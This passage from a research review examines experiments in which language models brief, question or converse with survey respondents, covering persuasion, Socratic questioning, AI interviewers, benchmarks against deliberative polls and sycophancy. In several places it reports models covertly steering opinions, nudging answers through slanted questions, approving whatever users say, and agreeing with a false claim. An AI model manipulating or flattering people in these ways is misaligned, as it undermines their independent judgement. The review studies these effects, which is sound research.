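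In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and found that neither version changed beliefs more than the ordinary one. The persuasive version supported a randomly chosen side, so it would have pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it. The reported comparison averages over both groups, so these effects could have cancelled out. The sycophantic version had the same problem, because it backed whatever each person already believed. This may be why the result differs from those of the many experiments in which models told to persuade changed people's views substantially.

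Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave 5,432 registered American voters AI-written material, either as an article or as a chatbot conversation with closely matched content. For some participants, the material warned about false rumours of election fraud before they read the rumours. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did, but only a tenth of participants were assigned to articles, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

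Experts from both sides can read a fixed text and object to a sentence before survey respondents see it, an advantage that these comparisons don't measure. If 1,000 respondents each question a chatbot, they receive 1,000 different briefings, and the experts can only check the transcripts afterwards. A chatbot is probably worth using where the background material is too long to read or respondents need very different things from it.

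### Opposing, reinforcing and balanced chatbots

Some designers want a briefing chatbot to give people arguments for and against their own views. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The 83 participants, mostly in their twenties, discussed with the chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One version disagreed with everything the participant argued, one agreed with everything, and a balanced version offered one argument for the participant's view and one against.

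After talking to the opposing chatbot, 16 of 27 people had changed their stance, compared with 9 of 27 for the reinforcing chatbot and 9 of 29 for the balanced one. The difference between the opposing and balanced versions was barely statistically significant, and would not have been if one fewer person in the opposing group had changed their stance. A summary table in the article also lists the difference between the opposing and reinforcing versions as significant, but it was not significant in the test reported in the text.

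These results provide almost no evidence on whether balance matters. The share of people who changed their stance was 2 percentage points lower with the balanced chatbot than with the reinforcing one, but the true difference could be anything from 27 points lower to 22 points higher. Oddly, a third of the reinforcing group changed their stance after a chatbot had agreed with all their arguments. Some of them may just have been undecided, since moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. Everyone who gave their opinion twice talked to a chatbot about the topic in between, so there is no way to tell how many would have changed anyway.

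Even a large experiment of this design would not show whether the balanced chatbot was fair. It gave one argument on each side, but one may have been much stronger than the other, and GPT-3.5 had no vetted source to draw them from.

### A briefing on the kidney question

Most of these experiments tested facts, party positions or votes, for which an official guide or a party platform can serve as the vetted source. For the kidney statement, researchers could load a chatbot with transplant statistics, and Ana would probably find the survival rates faster than in a leaflet. But if she asked whether it is fair to make a 60-year-old start waiting again, a chatbot restricted to statistics could not answer. If the researchers added essays by ethicists, it could summarise arguments on both sides, but they would have to decide which arguments to include, and they could not use registry data to make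 that choice.

None of the experiments shows that people weighed such arguments against each other. The one graded test of their reasoning, a week after BallotBot, found no improvement. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) found some signs of weighing in interviews for *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*. They gave 331 people in Germany a voting advice chatbot before the 2024 European election and later interviewed ten of them. They report that the chatbot prompted reflection, often without changing opinions. They also report rationalisation, in which people find reasons for what they already think. They had no control group, so they can't show how much of either the chatbot caused.

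Letting respondents ask their own questions may make rationalisation easier. Ana favours the younger patient, so she may ask only how many extra years a young recipient gains. The chatbot answers accurately from a vetted source, and she stays at 70 but is better informed and more certain. Ash and colleagues mention the risk that people see only information that suits their existing beliefs. The designers could have the chatbot add an important fact from the other side without being asked, but they would then choose what Ana hears, much as they would with a fixed briefing.

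## Experiments in which models only asked questions

A briefing chatbot has to select facts and arguments, even if Ana decides what to ask it. Some designers therefore have the model ask the questions and Ana answer them. In the strictest version, the model offers no opinions or information, so any reasons in the conversation should come from her.

### Designs for a questioning model

*Building an AI Reflection Agent for Policy Deliberation* (Ji, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes an agent designed at the University of Chicago for people preparing to debate a policy. It asks users what they know about the topic, whether they have personal experience of it, and what they think. The system passes requests for facts to a separate model, a step meant to reduce invented answers. The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 by playing different types of user. Claude 2 tended to answer questions instead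 of asking them. GPT-4 corrected a user who insisted on a false claim, but then agreed with the claim.

*Help Me Reflect* (2024) covers a simpler approach, in which an online discussion site prompts people to reflect. In a study with 120 participants, three kinds of prompt improved the quality of deliberation in different ways. Personas encouraged both balanced and opinionated contributions, while prompts about time led to more individual ones. Prompts can therefore influence what people say even when they contain no argument.

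Questions alone may prompt less reflection than questions combined with advice. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote down their thoughts, and the other three talked to a chatbot that asked questions, gave advice or did both. Raters who didn't know which group was which counted the reasons and strategies in each text. The group that got both questions and advice produced significantly more of them than any other group. Some people who got only questions complained of conversations that "weren't really going anywhere". But all four groups gave similar ratings of how deeply they had thought, and counting strategies may favour a chatbot that supplies some.

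*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that also does more than ask questions. It is designed for subjects like abortion and war. One model asks users what they believe, why, and how strongly, and has them confirm a summary. A second model then writes a profile of someone who disagrees, and a third argues from that profile. Writing the profile in advance is meant to keep the third model from drifting towards the user's view during the conversation.

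Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think tools that only help people reason from their own principles aren't enough for these subjects, because the other side starts from different principles. Ana could explain very well why she favours the younger patient and still never hear a good case for respecting the queue. But if the model makes that case, it is again choosing which arguments she hears. The researchers haven't yet tested whether CONSIDER leads to reflection or makes people more entrenched.

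### How a question can suggest an answer

Suppose Ana has rated the kidney statement 70, and the model asks her why. She types that the younger patient has more life ahead. The model asks whether she would say the same if the patients were 58 and 60, and she replies that two years shouldn't decide it. It asks how large the gap would have to be, and she says perhaps twenty years. Then it asks what she would say if the older patient had already waited five years longer. Ana hadn't thought about waiting time. She lowers her rating to 62, the model tells her that this makes sense, and the conversation ends.

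The model never stated an opinion, and its first question was open. But both of its examples made the case for the younger patient look weaker. If it had instead asked about patients aged 20 and 75, or about what a 20-year-old would lose by dying, her answer might have gone up to 78. The question about five years also introduced a consideration that she hadn't mentioned, much as a briefing would.

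A model can also steer people with fair questions if it challenges their answers until they give one it treats as reasonable. The model asked Ana four questions before she gave up 70 and none after she chose 62. If it had then asked why a long wait should count for more than thirty extra years of life, she might have gone back up.

The model Teng and colleagues used for covert steering had instructions to avoid taking sides and to end each round with a key question. Someone reading only one of its questions might not have noticed anything wrong.

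Answering a question can also be more persuasive than reading an argument. Park and colleagues based a later chatbot on an approach called "saying-is-believing", in which people come to accept an idea by putting it into their own words and connecting it to their own experience. If the model asks Ana for the best reason to give the older patient the kidney, she will supply the argument herself and may find it more convincing because it is hers.

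Ji and colleagues planned an experiment that could detect this kind of influence. They would assign some people to a neutral questioner and others to one secretly instructed to guide them towards a position, then ask everyone whether they had noticed any persuasion. With a biased questioner for each side, the experiment would measure steering. Survey researchers could also reduce the problem by writing the questions in mirrored pairs, such as one about patients aged 58 and 60 and one about patients aged 20 and 75. They could also have the model question a new answer as thoroughly as the old one.

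### The deliberation.io experiments

The largest test of Socratic dialogue took place on deliberation.io, the platform that Washington, D.C. began using in 2025. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes modules that organisers can combine, including rating scales, background texts, votes on other people's comments and an AI that asks Socratic questions. According to the paper, the AI is meant to prompt reflection while participants direct the conversation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that partners in the United States and Ghana have used the platform for discussions of real policies.

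*Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on the platform with about 5,000 participants in total. The first was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. The registered plan, by Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, and others, describes five groups:

- In the Socratic dialogue, a model asked open questions about the participant's position and gave no opinions or answers.
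- In reflective writing, participants wrote four or five sentences supporting their view without any AI.
- In emotion regulation, a model asked how participants felt about the issue and helped them take a calmer or more neutral perspective.
- In grammar correction, a model improved participants' language but not their arguments.
- A waiting group did nothing for two minutes, about as long as the researchers expected the dialogue or the writing to take.

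The Socratic dialogue significantly moderated extreme positions compared with reflective writing, emotion regulation and grammar correction. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the difference, because people in those groups could also start out extreme. The novelty of talking to an AI can't easily explain it either, because two of the comparison groups also talked to one.

Braley planned for 300 people per group and expected to be able to detect a difference of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points in the share who compromised. To be statistically significant, an estimate usually has to be at least about 70 percent of that size, which would be 4 to 7 points here. The threshold would be higher in an analysis of only the people with extreme positions. A difference of 4 to 7 points would be a considerable effect for a two-minute conversation, but when an experiment can detect only fairly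 large effects, its significant estimates tend to be too large.

The second experiment compared the Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the change was not limited to their ratings. The effect was largest for abortion, the issue on which supporters of the two parties had agreed most at the start, but with only three issues this may be a coincidence.

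After a month, the results were mixed, and the questions had little effect on participants' views of issues they hadn't discussed. If two minutes of questions had taught people a general habit of considering the other side, their positions on those issues should have softened too. They more likely learned or noticed something about the issue they discussed.

Both experiments were preregistered, which limits researchers' freedom to choose their analysis after seeing the data. This is less reassuring for the first experiment, because many people may have taken part before it was registered. The registry lists the registration date as 26 February 2025 and the intervention dates as 6 to 28 February. The researchers could still have written the plan earlier.

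### More perspectives, but no better arguments

Braley's plan had two main outcomes, both of which the researchers hoped to improve: how far people moved from an extreme position towards the middle, and how thoughtful their arguments were. An analysis of the conversations found that people who moderated their positions had considered more alternative perspectives, but their arguments hadn't improved.

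This result is surprising for supporters of deliberation, who usually expect people to change their minds because reasoning leads them to a better argument. It may not be bad news, because if Ana realises that a reasonable person could favour the older patient, she has a reason to move from 95 to 80 even if she can't explain her own position any better than before. Participants also had only a couple of minutes, which is enough to think of someone who disagrees but hardly enough to construct a better argument.

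A model can push people towards the middle without taking either side. If it asks everyone how the issue looks to their opponents, people at 95 will think of reasons to go down and people at 5 will think of reasons to go up. The middle of the scale is a position like any other, though many people find it more reasonable. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the AI. They also doubt that moderation is the right goal when both sides of a moral disagreement have coherent principles.

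The comparison with reflective writing shows that a short period of thought wasn't enough by itself to moderate people's answers. But people in that group had instructions to support their own view, which may have made them more committed to it. A better comparison would give people the same Socratic questions as a printed list. If the list moderated their answers as much as the dialogue did, the effect would come from the questions, and researchers wouldn't need a model to produce it.

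*Beyond argumentation* treats the finding that participants in the different groups felt equally in control as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. This is weak evidence, because people in the conspiracy experiments rated a model no more biased when it was misleading them, and the influence of a good question is even harder to notice than that of a false claim.

### Why did unsure people move most?

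The moderation was concentrated among people who started with low confidence in their position, were susceptible to cues from political leaders, or rarely talked to supporters of the other party. A voter might hold an extreme position without much confidence if she picked the strongest option because her party does. The respondent imagined by Wuttke and colleagues, who took her opinion from her family, would be in a similar situation.

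Such a person could realize that she has few reasons of her own when asked a question like "What makes you think so?" Moving towards the middle would then be honest, because her first answer was stronger than she could support. The finding about cross-party conversations fits this explanation, since people who rarely hear the other side have more to discover when they try to imagine it.

The finding about political leaders suggests a less favorable explanation. People who readily adopt a leader's opinion may also be quick to guess which answer they are expected to give a chatbot. If it asks why they are so sure, they may take the question as a hint that they shouldn't be. In that case, they would be deferring to the chatbot instead of the party, and their new answer would be no more independent than the old one.

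Unsure people probably give less consistent answers, but the resulting regression to the mean should be similar in every group. The researchers may also have compared many kinds of participants and found some of the differences by chance.

Researchers could distinguish the first two explanations by varying the slant of the questions. If unsure people moved towards the middle whichever side the questions favoured, they would probably be noticing gaps in their own reasoning. They would probably be taking hints from the questions if they followed the slant more than confident people did. Survey researchers need to know which explanation is right, because respondents are likely to be unsure about many of the questions for which a dialogue seems most useful.

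### A questioning model for data labellers

Most moral questions have no answer key to show whether questioning helped. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) used a task that partly had one. They asked 133 people who label text for training AI systems to label two items each. One was a product review that might be sarcastic, and the other was a sentence that might express a relation between a person and a place, such as whether a sentence about Litvinenko dying "in his home in London" says that he lived there.

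The labellers then discussed each item with Claude 3 Haiku, an older, small model. Its instructions were to question their reasoning without adding outside knowledge, and to encourage them to confirm their label once the reasoning was sound. Afterwards they could change the label. On relation items with a known answer, accuracy rose from 53.5 to 64.79 percent. In a 2018 study in which labellers discussed the same items with each other, final accuracy was 48.86 percent. For sarcasm, which has no agreed right answer, the share of labels that people changed did not differ significantly between the two studies.

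The 16-point difference on the relation task is uncertain because the 64.79 percent accuracy comes from only 71 labels. The number of correct labels rose from 38 to 46, a net gain of eight. The margin of error for the final accuracy is about 11 percentage points either way.

The old study also had a larger share of hard cases. The correct answer was "not expressed" for 74 percent of its labels, compared with 63 percent in the new study, and people in both studies tended to see a relation that wasn't there. With the new study's proportions, accuracy in the old study would have been about 54 percent before discussion and 55 percent afterwards. The two groups would then have started with about the same accuracy, and the final difference would have been 9 percentage points instead of 16.

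Comparing an experiment with a published study has other weaknesses. Nobody assigned the labellers to a model or a human partner at random. The studies took place years apart, and the people in them may have differed in pay, experience and motivation. The 2018 figures also include some labels that nobody discussed because the labellers hadn't disagreed enough, and these had less chance to improve. Khadar and colleagues needed two more groups in their own experiment, one that discussed the items with other people and one that only looked at them a second time.

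A labeller who always chose "not expressed" would have been right 63 percent of the time, almost as often as people were after the dialogue. Most of the useful changes were towards that label. Where the relation was expressed, correct labels fell from 18 to 17. Khadar and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrongly told people that the text had to state the relation explicitly, and once said outright that "not expressed" was more accurate. They describe such cases as rare, but even a slight push towards the more common label would have raised accuracy without improving people's reasoning.

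The dialogue also made people more confident. Across both tasks, the share of labels people felt very sure about rose from 58 to 85 percent, while that share hardly changed in the 2018 study. The model's most common type of message was approval of the person's label. One labeller felt more confident because the chatbot understood the explanation, which suggested that other people would too. Another said that you could "steam roll the AI". So a model that offers no opinion on the question can still be sycophantic by approving whatever the respondent says. Ana might stay at 70 and feel much surer of it only because the model said her reasons were clear.

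### AI interviewers

Survey researchers also use questioning models to get fuller answers. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with 1,800 people. During the survey, the chatbots asked for more detail and suggested categories for people's answers. The answers became more detailed and informative, but the respondents' experience was slightly worse. People also tended to agree when a chatbot proposed a category, even if it didn't fit. If an AI asks Ana "So you mainly care about fairness?", she may say "yes" just to be polite.

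Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether such interviews change opinions. They randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey about legal status for undocumented immigrants and about tariffs. In three versions, an AI interviewer asked about people's reasons before the rating question, after it, or without any rating question in that part of the survey. In the other two, people either answered one fixed question after each rating, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", or only gave ratings. The researchers instructed the AI not to ask leading questions.

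People who talked to the AI before rating the immigration statement supported legal status by 0.35 points more on a seven-point scale. That is about 0.18 standard deviations, half the effect of Kalla's single open attempt at persuasion, even though this AI was not supposed to persuade anyone. There was no such effect on tariffs. The conversation may not explain all of the immigration effect, because only the people who had talked to the AI were told, in the introduction to the rating question, that they had now "thought it through".

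Everyone answered the rating questions again at the end of the survey. People who had defended their first answer to the AI were more likely to change it than people who had only given ratings, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. For the fixed question, the increases were 6 and 3 points. On immigration, the AI interview moved answers slightly towards the extremes, by an average of 0.064 points, which is equivalent to 6 or 7 people in every hundred moving one step outwards. The fixed question had almost the same effect, at 0.057 points, so the cause may be having to justify an answer at all.

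These results seem to contradict the deliberation.io experiments, in which questions made people more moderate, but both could be right. The deliberation.io experiments found moderation among people with extreme positions, who had little room to become more extreme, while Austin and colleagues averaged over everyone. People in the middle may discover that they have a view when they have to give reasons. The questions also differed. Asking people why they hold a view invites them to defend it, while Socratic questioning may lead them to examine it.

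The order of the questions also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had rated the policy first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. Austin and colleagues conclude that researchers have no clear way to decide whether the quick answer or the one after an interview is the "true" attitude. The AI broke one of its instructions in about half the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. An automated check flagged it for correcting respondents in about 6 percent of interviews and pushing back in about 5 percent, though the researchers think both figures are overestimates.

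### People who leave before the end

A dialogue takes effort, and people who dislike it may quit, as many did in a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies psychology to policy. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers four groups of adults in Britain and the United States who answered a series of decision problems, including the trolley problem. One group had no model, and another could click to consult one. The other two groups had to send the model at least one message before answering each problem. The model gave advice to one of these groups. In the other, the reflective group, it asked questions and was instructed not to give answers.

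The approval rates and gaps in the table are approximate and follow from BIT's regression results.

| Group | Started | Finished | Approved of switching the track | Approved of pushing the man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,301 | 1,225 (94%) | 85% | 14% | 71 points |
| Model available on a click | 1,285 | 1,072 (83%) | 85% | 19% | 66 points |
| Model gave advice | 1,301 | 908 (70%) | 88% | 21% | 67 points |
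| Model asked questions | 1,221 | 791 (65%) | 83% | 27% | 56 points |

BIT suggests that the questions made people notice how similar the two dilemmas are and judge them more consistently. But the regression appears to use each person's answer to the first dilemma they saw, before they could compare the two. A simpler description is that more people in the reflective group approved of pushing the man. The model's instructions included the sample question "What would a successful outcome look like?", which may have drawn attention to the five people that pushing him would save.

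Dropout could also account for part of the difference. Suppose 1,000 people start with the pushing dilemma in the reflective group, and 140 of them approve of pushing, the same share as in the group without a model. The questions change nobody's mind, but 350 people leave, and all of them disapprove of pushing. Among those who finish, approval is

140 / 650 ≈ 22 percent

Approval has risen by 8 points although nobody has reconsidered anything. Even this extreme assumption produces less than the observed 27 percent, but the gap could also narrow if people who saw the switching dilemma left in the opposite pattern. BIT's worst-case calculations show that some of its results could shrink substantially or reverse, and it lists the trolley problem among those at risk. People who finished were younger on average than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median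 income.

The group that received advice is a better comparison for the reflective group, because almost as many people dropped out of it. The gap between the two dilemmas was still about 10 points smaller in the reflective group, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. So the questions probably had some effect, although people may quit for different reasons when a model questions them than when it gives them advice.

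On problems with a better and a worse answer, advice helped more than questions. BIT asked people to choose a taxi route after a bad trip on the route that was more reliable overall. Without a model, a bad trip raised the share who switched to the less reliable route by 32 percentage points. Advice cut this effect to 10 points, while questions made no significant difference. When participants later faced two similar problems without AI, the groups did about equally well, so neither the questions nor the advice seems to have taught a lasting skill.

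Long dialogues don't always make people quit. Austin and colleagues lost only 10 of the 2,253 people they recruited, all before the interviews began. Their participants received a flat $3 and discussed two issues, whereas BIT's participants had to discuss one problem after another with the model and wait up to ten seconds for each reply. Where many people quit, researchers could offer them the remaining survey questions without the model. Comparing their answers with those of people who finished the dialogue would show whether the two groups had differed from the start.

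## Opinion change after talking to a model compared with human deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues designed their experiment to compare how people's answers change after a chat with a language model and after a long discussion with other people. They took proposals from four deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had run in the United States, and had new respondents discuss them with a model instead of with other citizens.

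| Deliberative poll | Subject | American participants | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | Taxes and benefits | 523 | 9 |
| America in One Room, 2021 | Climate and energy | 962 | 12 |
| America in One Room, 2022 | Voting and elections | 582 | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | How AI chatbots should behave | 393 | 36 |

The 65 proposals cover 12 topics and range from a wealth tax to whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues where the facts had changed too much since the polls.

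Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, and participants read that the chat was an opportunity to explore their views. For each topic, about 255 people discussed the topic itself and about 85 rated the same proposals but talked about travel.

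Of those who discussed their topic, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Ignoring direction, ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on American policy and 1.30 points on chatbots. Some of this change is random, since people who mark a 6 may well mark a 7 ten minutes later without having changed their minds.

### How closely the changes matched

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the chats. The association was significant for the 29 policy proposals (p = 0.02) and for the 36 about chatbots (p = 0.01). The association was not significant among the people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

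The article plots the correlations but doesn't give their coefficients, and a p-value doesn't show how strong an association is. If we treat the proposals as independent observations, we can roughly estimate each coefficient from the number of proposals and the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value.

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

For the policy proposals this gives 2.47 / √(2.47² + 27) ≈ 0.43, and for the chatbot proposals about 0.42. With a correlation of 0.43, the poll results would account for about 18 percent of the variation in the chat results. But the proposals aren't independent. Three of them, for example, concern the same voting system in local, state and congressional elections. A test that allows for this would usually need a stronger correlation to reach the same p-value. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that chance errors in both sets of averages weaken the measured correlation,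 so the true association is probably stronger.

The travel group had a third as many people, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. Showing that the discussion mattered requires testing directly whether the association was stronger in one group than in the other.

A correlation is also unaffected by any shift that all proposals share. Suppose support for three proposals changes by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points in a poll, and by +0.2, +0.4 and +0.6 points after chats with a model that describes every proposal favorably. The correlation is 1, even though the first proposal lost support in the poll and gained support after the chats.

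The six models had similar effects. Changes in users' ratings differed significantly between models on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference could be a chance result of running many tests. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for a difference between two models on one proposal is about 0.85 points, nearly as large as the average change in a person's rating. The experiment is therefore better at ruling out large differences across all topics than on any single topic. If the models share a lean, finding a neutral one to help produce reference answers is harder.

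Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities. As in the conspiracy experiments, people's opinions of a conversation poorly predicted how it changed their views.

### A fair procedure as the standard

People who disagree about a wealth tax won't agree on which way a model should move its users' opinions, but they might agree on what counts as a fair way to change people's minds. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll is a good candidate, because participants get balanced information, hear from people who disagree with them, and change their minds mainly for reasons they recognise as good. If a model moves people's opinions in similar directions to a deliberative poll, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable.

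In the blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that using human deliberation as a benchmark for models assumes that opinion changes in the polls come mainly from information, reflection and discussion. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and they don't consider a correlation of 1 between the two sets of opinion changes ideal. A model might tell people something important that a poll's briefing left out, and the benchmark would then penalise the better source. They would be concerned by a correlation of zero, and especially by a negative one.

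This makes the benchmark more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. If models had consistently moved people in the opposite direction from the polls, that would have needed an explanation. A positive correlation has several possible explanations, only some of which are reassuring.

The best of these is that people learned much the same things from a model as from the briefing and the experts. Many Americans know little about ranked choice voting, and those who have just learned how it works may well react alike, whoever explained it. But suppose a deliberative poll lowers the average answer to the kidney statement by 8 points because participants learn how many older patients die waiting, while a model lowers it by 8 points in another sample by saying, without giving reasons, that most ethicists favour the queue. Both would score the same on the benchmark, and Landes and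 colleagues found that advice without reasons can move people as much as advice with good reasons. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that models could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons. They recommend also testing whether models increase belief in true information and represent different viewpoints fairly.

The models may also have learned from the polls themselves, though this is an inference that the experiment didn't test. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, before developers released these models, and the lab publishes material about its polls online. A model that repeated arguments from the briefing might lead people to respond as the original participants had, even if it hadn't memorised that support for a proposal rose. The match would then be weaker evidence that two independent processes produce the same result. Researchers could avoid the problem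 by using a deliberative poll that took place after the models' training.

### How people influence each other in deliberative polls

Human deliberation is also subject to questionable influence. Hewitt and colleagues note that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing and can't do so from a "view from nowhere". Participants also influence each other. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. They used language models to classify 6,232 statements from 116 small groups by whether the speaker supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes, and introduced new ideas.

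People's opinions moved towards the views expressed in their group. The researchers scored each statement 0 for opposition, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support. A group whose average was one unit higher ended up 1.6 points more favourable on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for its initial opinions. People who had said nothing about the proposal also moved, by about 1.2 points. The relationship was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes, but no stronger in groups that introduced more new ideas.

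These are correlations, and a group that the briefing had already convinced would also speak more favourably. But if the discussion did cause the change, people's answers depended partly on who happened to be in the room, and a good anecdote may have counted for more than a new argument. Averaging over many groups removes most of the effect of who was in each group, but it doesn't remove a slant in the briefing, because every group read the same one.

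So the assumption behind the benchmark is plausible but only partly true. A deliberative poll includes persuasion by other citizens and probably some conformity. But its advantage over a chat with a model is that the people doing the persuading come from a random sample of the public and disagree with each other.

### The spread of opinion

Averages can match even when people end up further apart in one case and closer together in the other, and Hewitt and colleagues found a difference of this kind. The spread of answers is their standard deviation, and the gap between the parties is the difference between the average Democratic and Republican answers, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

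| Measure | Change in the polls | Change after the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | −0.13 | +0.11 (policy), +0.10 (chatbots) |
| Gap between the parties | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread was significant compared with the same people's first answers, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of the increase might not be due to discussing the topic.

A control group is even more important for interpreting the fall in the spread of answers in the polls. The 2023 Meta forum also took place outside the United States, and Goyal and colleagues compared its 1,529 participants in four countries with 1,094 people who only answered the questionnaire twice. The variance of answers, the square of the standard deviation, fell by 9.3 percent on the median question among those who deliberated and by 5.8 percent among those who didn't. Converted to standard deviations,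 the falls are about 4.8 and 2.9 percent, so the group that didn't deliberate converged more than half as much as the group that did.

An earlier Meta forum, held in 2022 on online safety and virtual worlds, produced the opposite pattern. On the median question, variance fell by 4.0 percent among participants who deliberated and by 6.8 percent among controls, and deliberation increased disagreement on 28 of 71 questions. Deliberation doesn't reliably bring opinions together, and simply comparing −0.13 with +0.1 probably exaggerates the difference between people and models.

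The gap between the parties is better evidence than the spread, because random changes in individual answers can alter the spread but largely cancel out in each party's average. The gap changed by 0.03 points after the chats (p = 0.71), which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, so a fall as large as the 0.31 points in the polls is unlikely. Talking to a model seems to have left Democrats and Republicans about as far apart as before.

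Neither measure shows whether individuals reconsidered. If everyone moves halfway towards the middle, the spread shrinks, but the person who was most in favour is still most in favour. Goyal and colleagues therefore also measure what they call opinion mixing, or how much the order of participants changes. They look at every pair of participants and compute

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

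τ is 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if half of the pairs swap. In the 2023 forum, the median τ was 0.327 among people who deliberated and 0.385 among the controls, who only answered twice. These medians correspond to about 34 percent of pairs swapping places with deliberation and 31 percent without it. τ was lower with deliberation on 41 of 44 questions.

The difference is consistent but small. Perhaps more strikingly, nearly a third of pairs changed order among the controls, although nobody had given them anything to read or discuss. Many unaided answers are evidently not very stable. Deliberation also helped people form opinions. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 percent among those who deliberated, but hardly changed among the controls.

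Researchers could calculate τ for chats too. If a sycophantic model moves Ana from 70 to 78 and her neighbour from 30 to 22, their order stays the same. If both reconsider, they may well change places. But careless answers also change the order, and so would a model that gave different people different advice. A larger change in order would therefore show that people's answers had changed in different ways, but not that they had reasoned well.

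### Does sycophancy explain the missing convergence?

The models didn't reduce disagreement, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because models are more sycophantic than political opponents. They didn't test this explanation, and newer experiments support only part of it.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far. The 616 participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after. The researchers gave the model no position in one group and told it to maintain one of the two opposing positions in two others, but never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

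Compared with the control group, opinions moved by −0.96 points when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough and by +0.38 points when it argued that feminism had gone too far. Steering was therefore (0.38 − (−0.96)) / 2 = 0.67 points, and the common part was (0.38 + (−0.96)) / 2 = −0.29 points. When the model had no assigned position, opinions moved by −0.37 points, close to the common part.

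Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to the model leaning toward one side. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it introduced new evidence in 98 percent of conversations and engaged with the user's own reasons in 85 percent. When it argued the opposite, the figures were 88 and 52 percent, and it often hedged or changed the subject. They acknowledge that there may also be fewer widely accepted arguments for that side. Either way, sycophancy does not easily explain the change of −0.37 points, because a model that only echoed its users would have moved them in both directions.

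The researchers also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify each conversation as sycophantic or not. It labeled 98 percent of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, and about 87 percent of the others. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, though people who had a sycophantic conversation felt that the model agreed with them more, and found it more pleasant and persuasive.

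This is weaker evidence against sycophancy than it seems. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and the margin of error for the effect of those conversations was about half a point either way, more than the whole effect of the model without an assigned position. The definition of sycophancy also included disagreeing too gently to challenge the user's view, which is partly a matter of politeness. Hewitt and colleagues were thinking of a model that takes the user's side, which may have a different effect.

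The model without an assigned position shifted people's opinions more if they had initially disagreed with its lean. Two people who started 5 points apart ended up about 0.6 points closer together than a similar pair in the control group. Although the model almost always flattered its users, it still reduced disagreement slightly, apparently by drawing people towards its own position.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also reports depolarising effects from conversations with an ordinary chatbot that was measurably sycophantic. Perhaps people discount the flattery and take in the arguments, or sycophancy may affect how sure they are more than what they think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which sycophantic models increased people's confidence. A rating from 0 to 10 for a wealth tax doesn't measure confidence directly.

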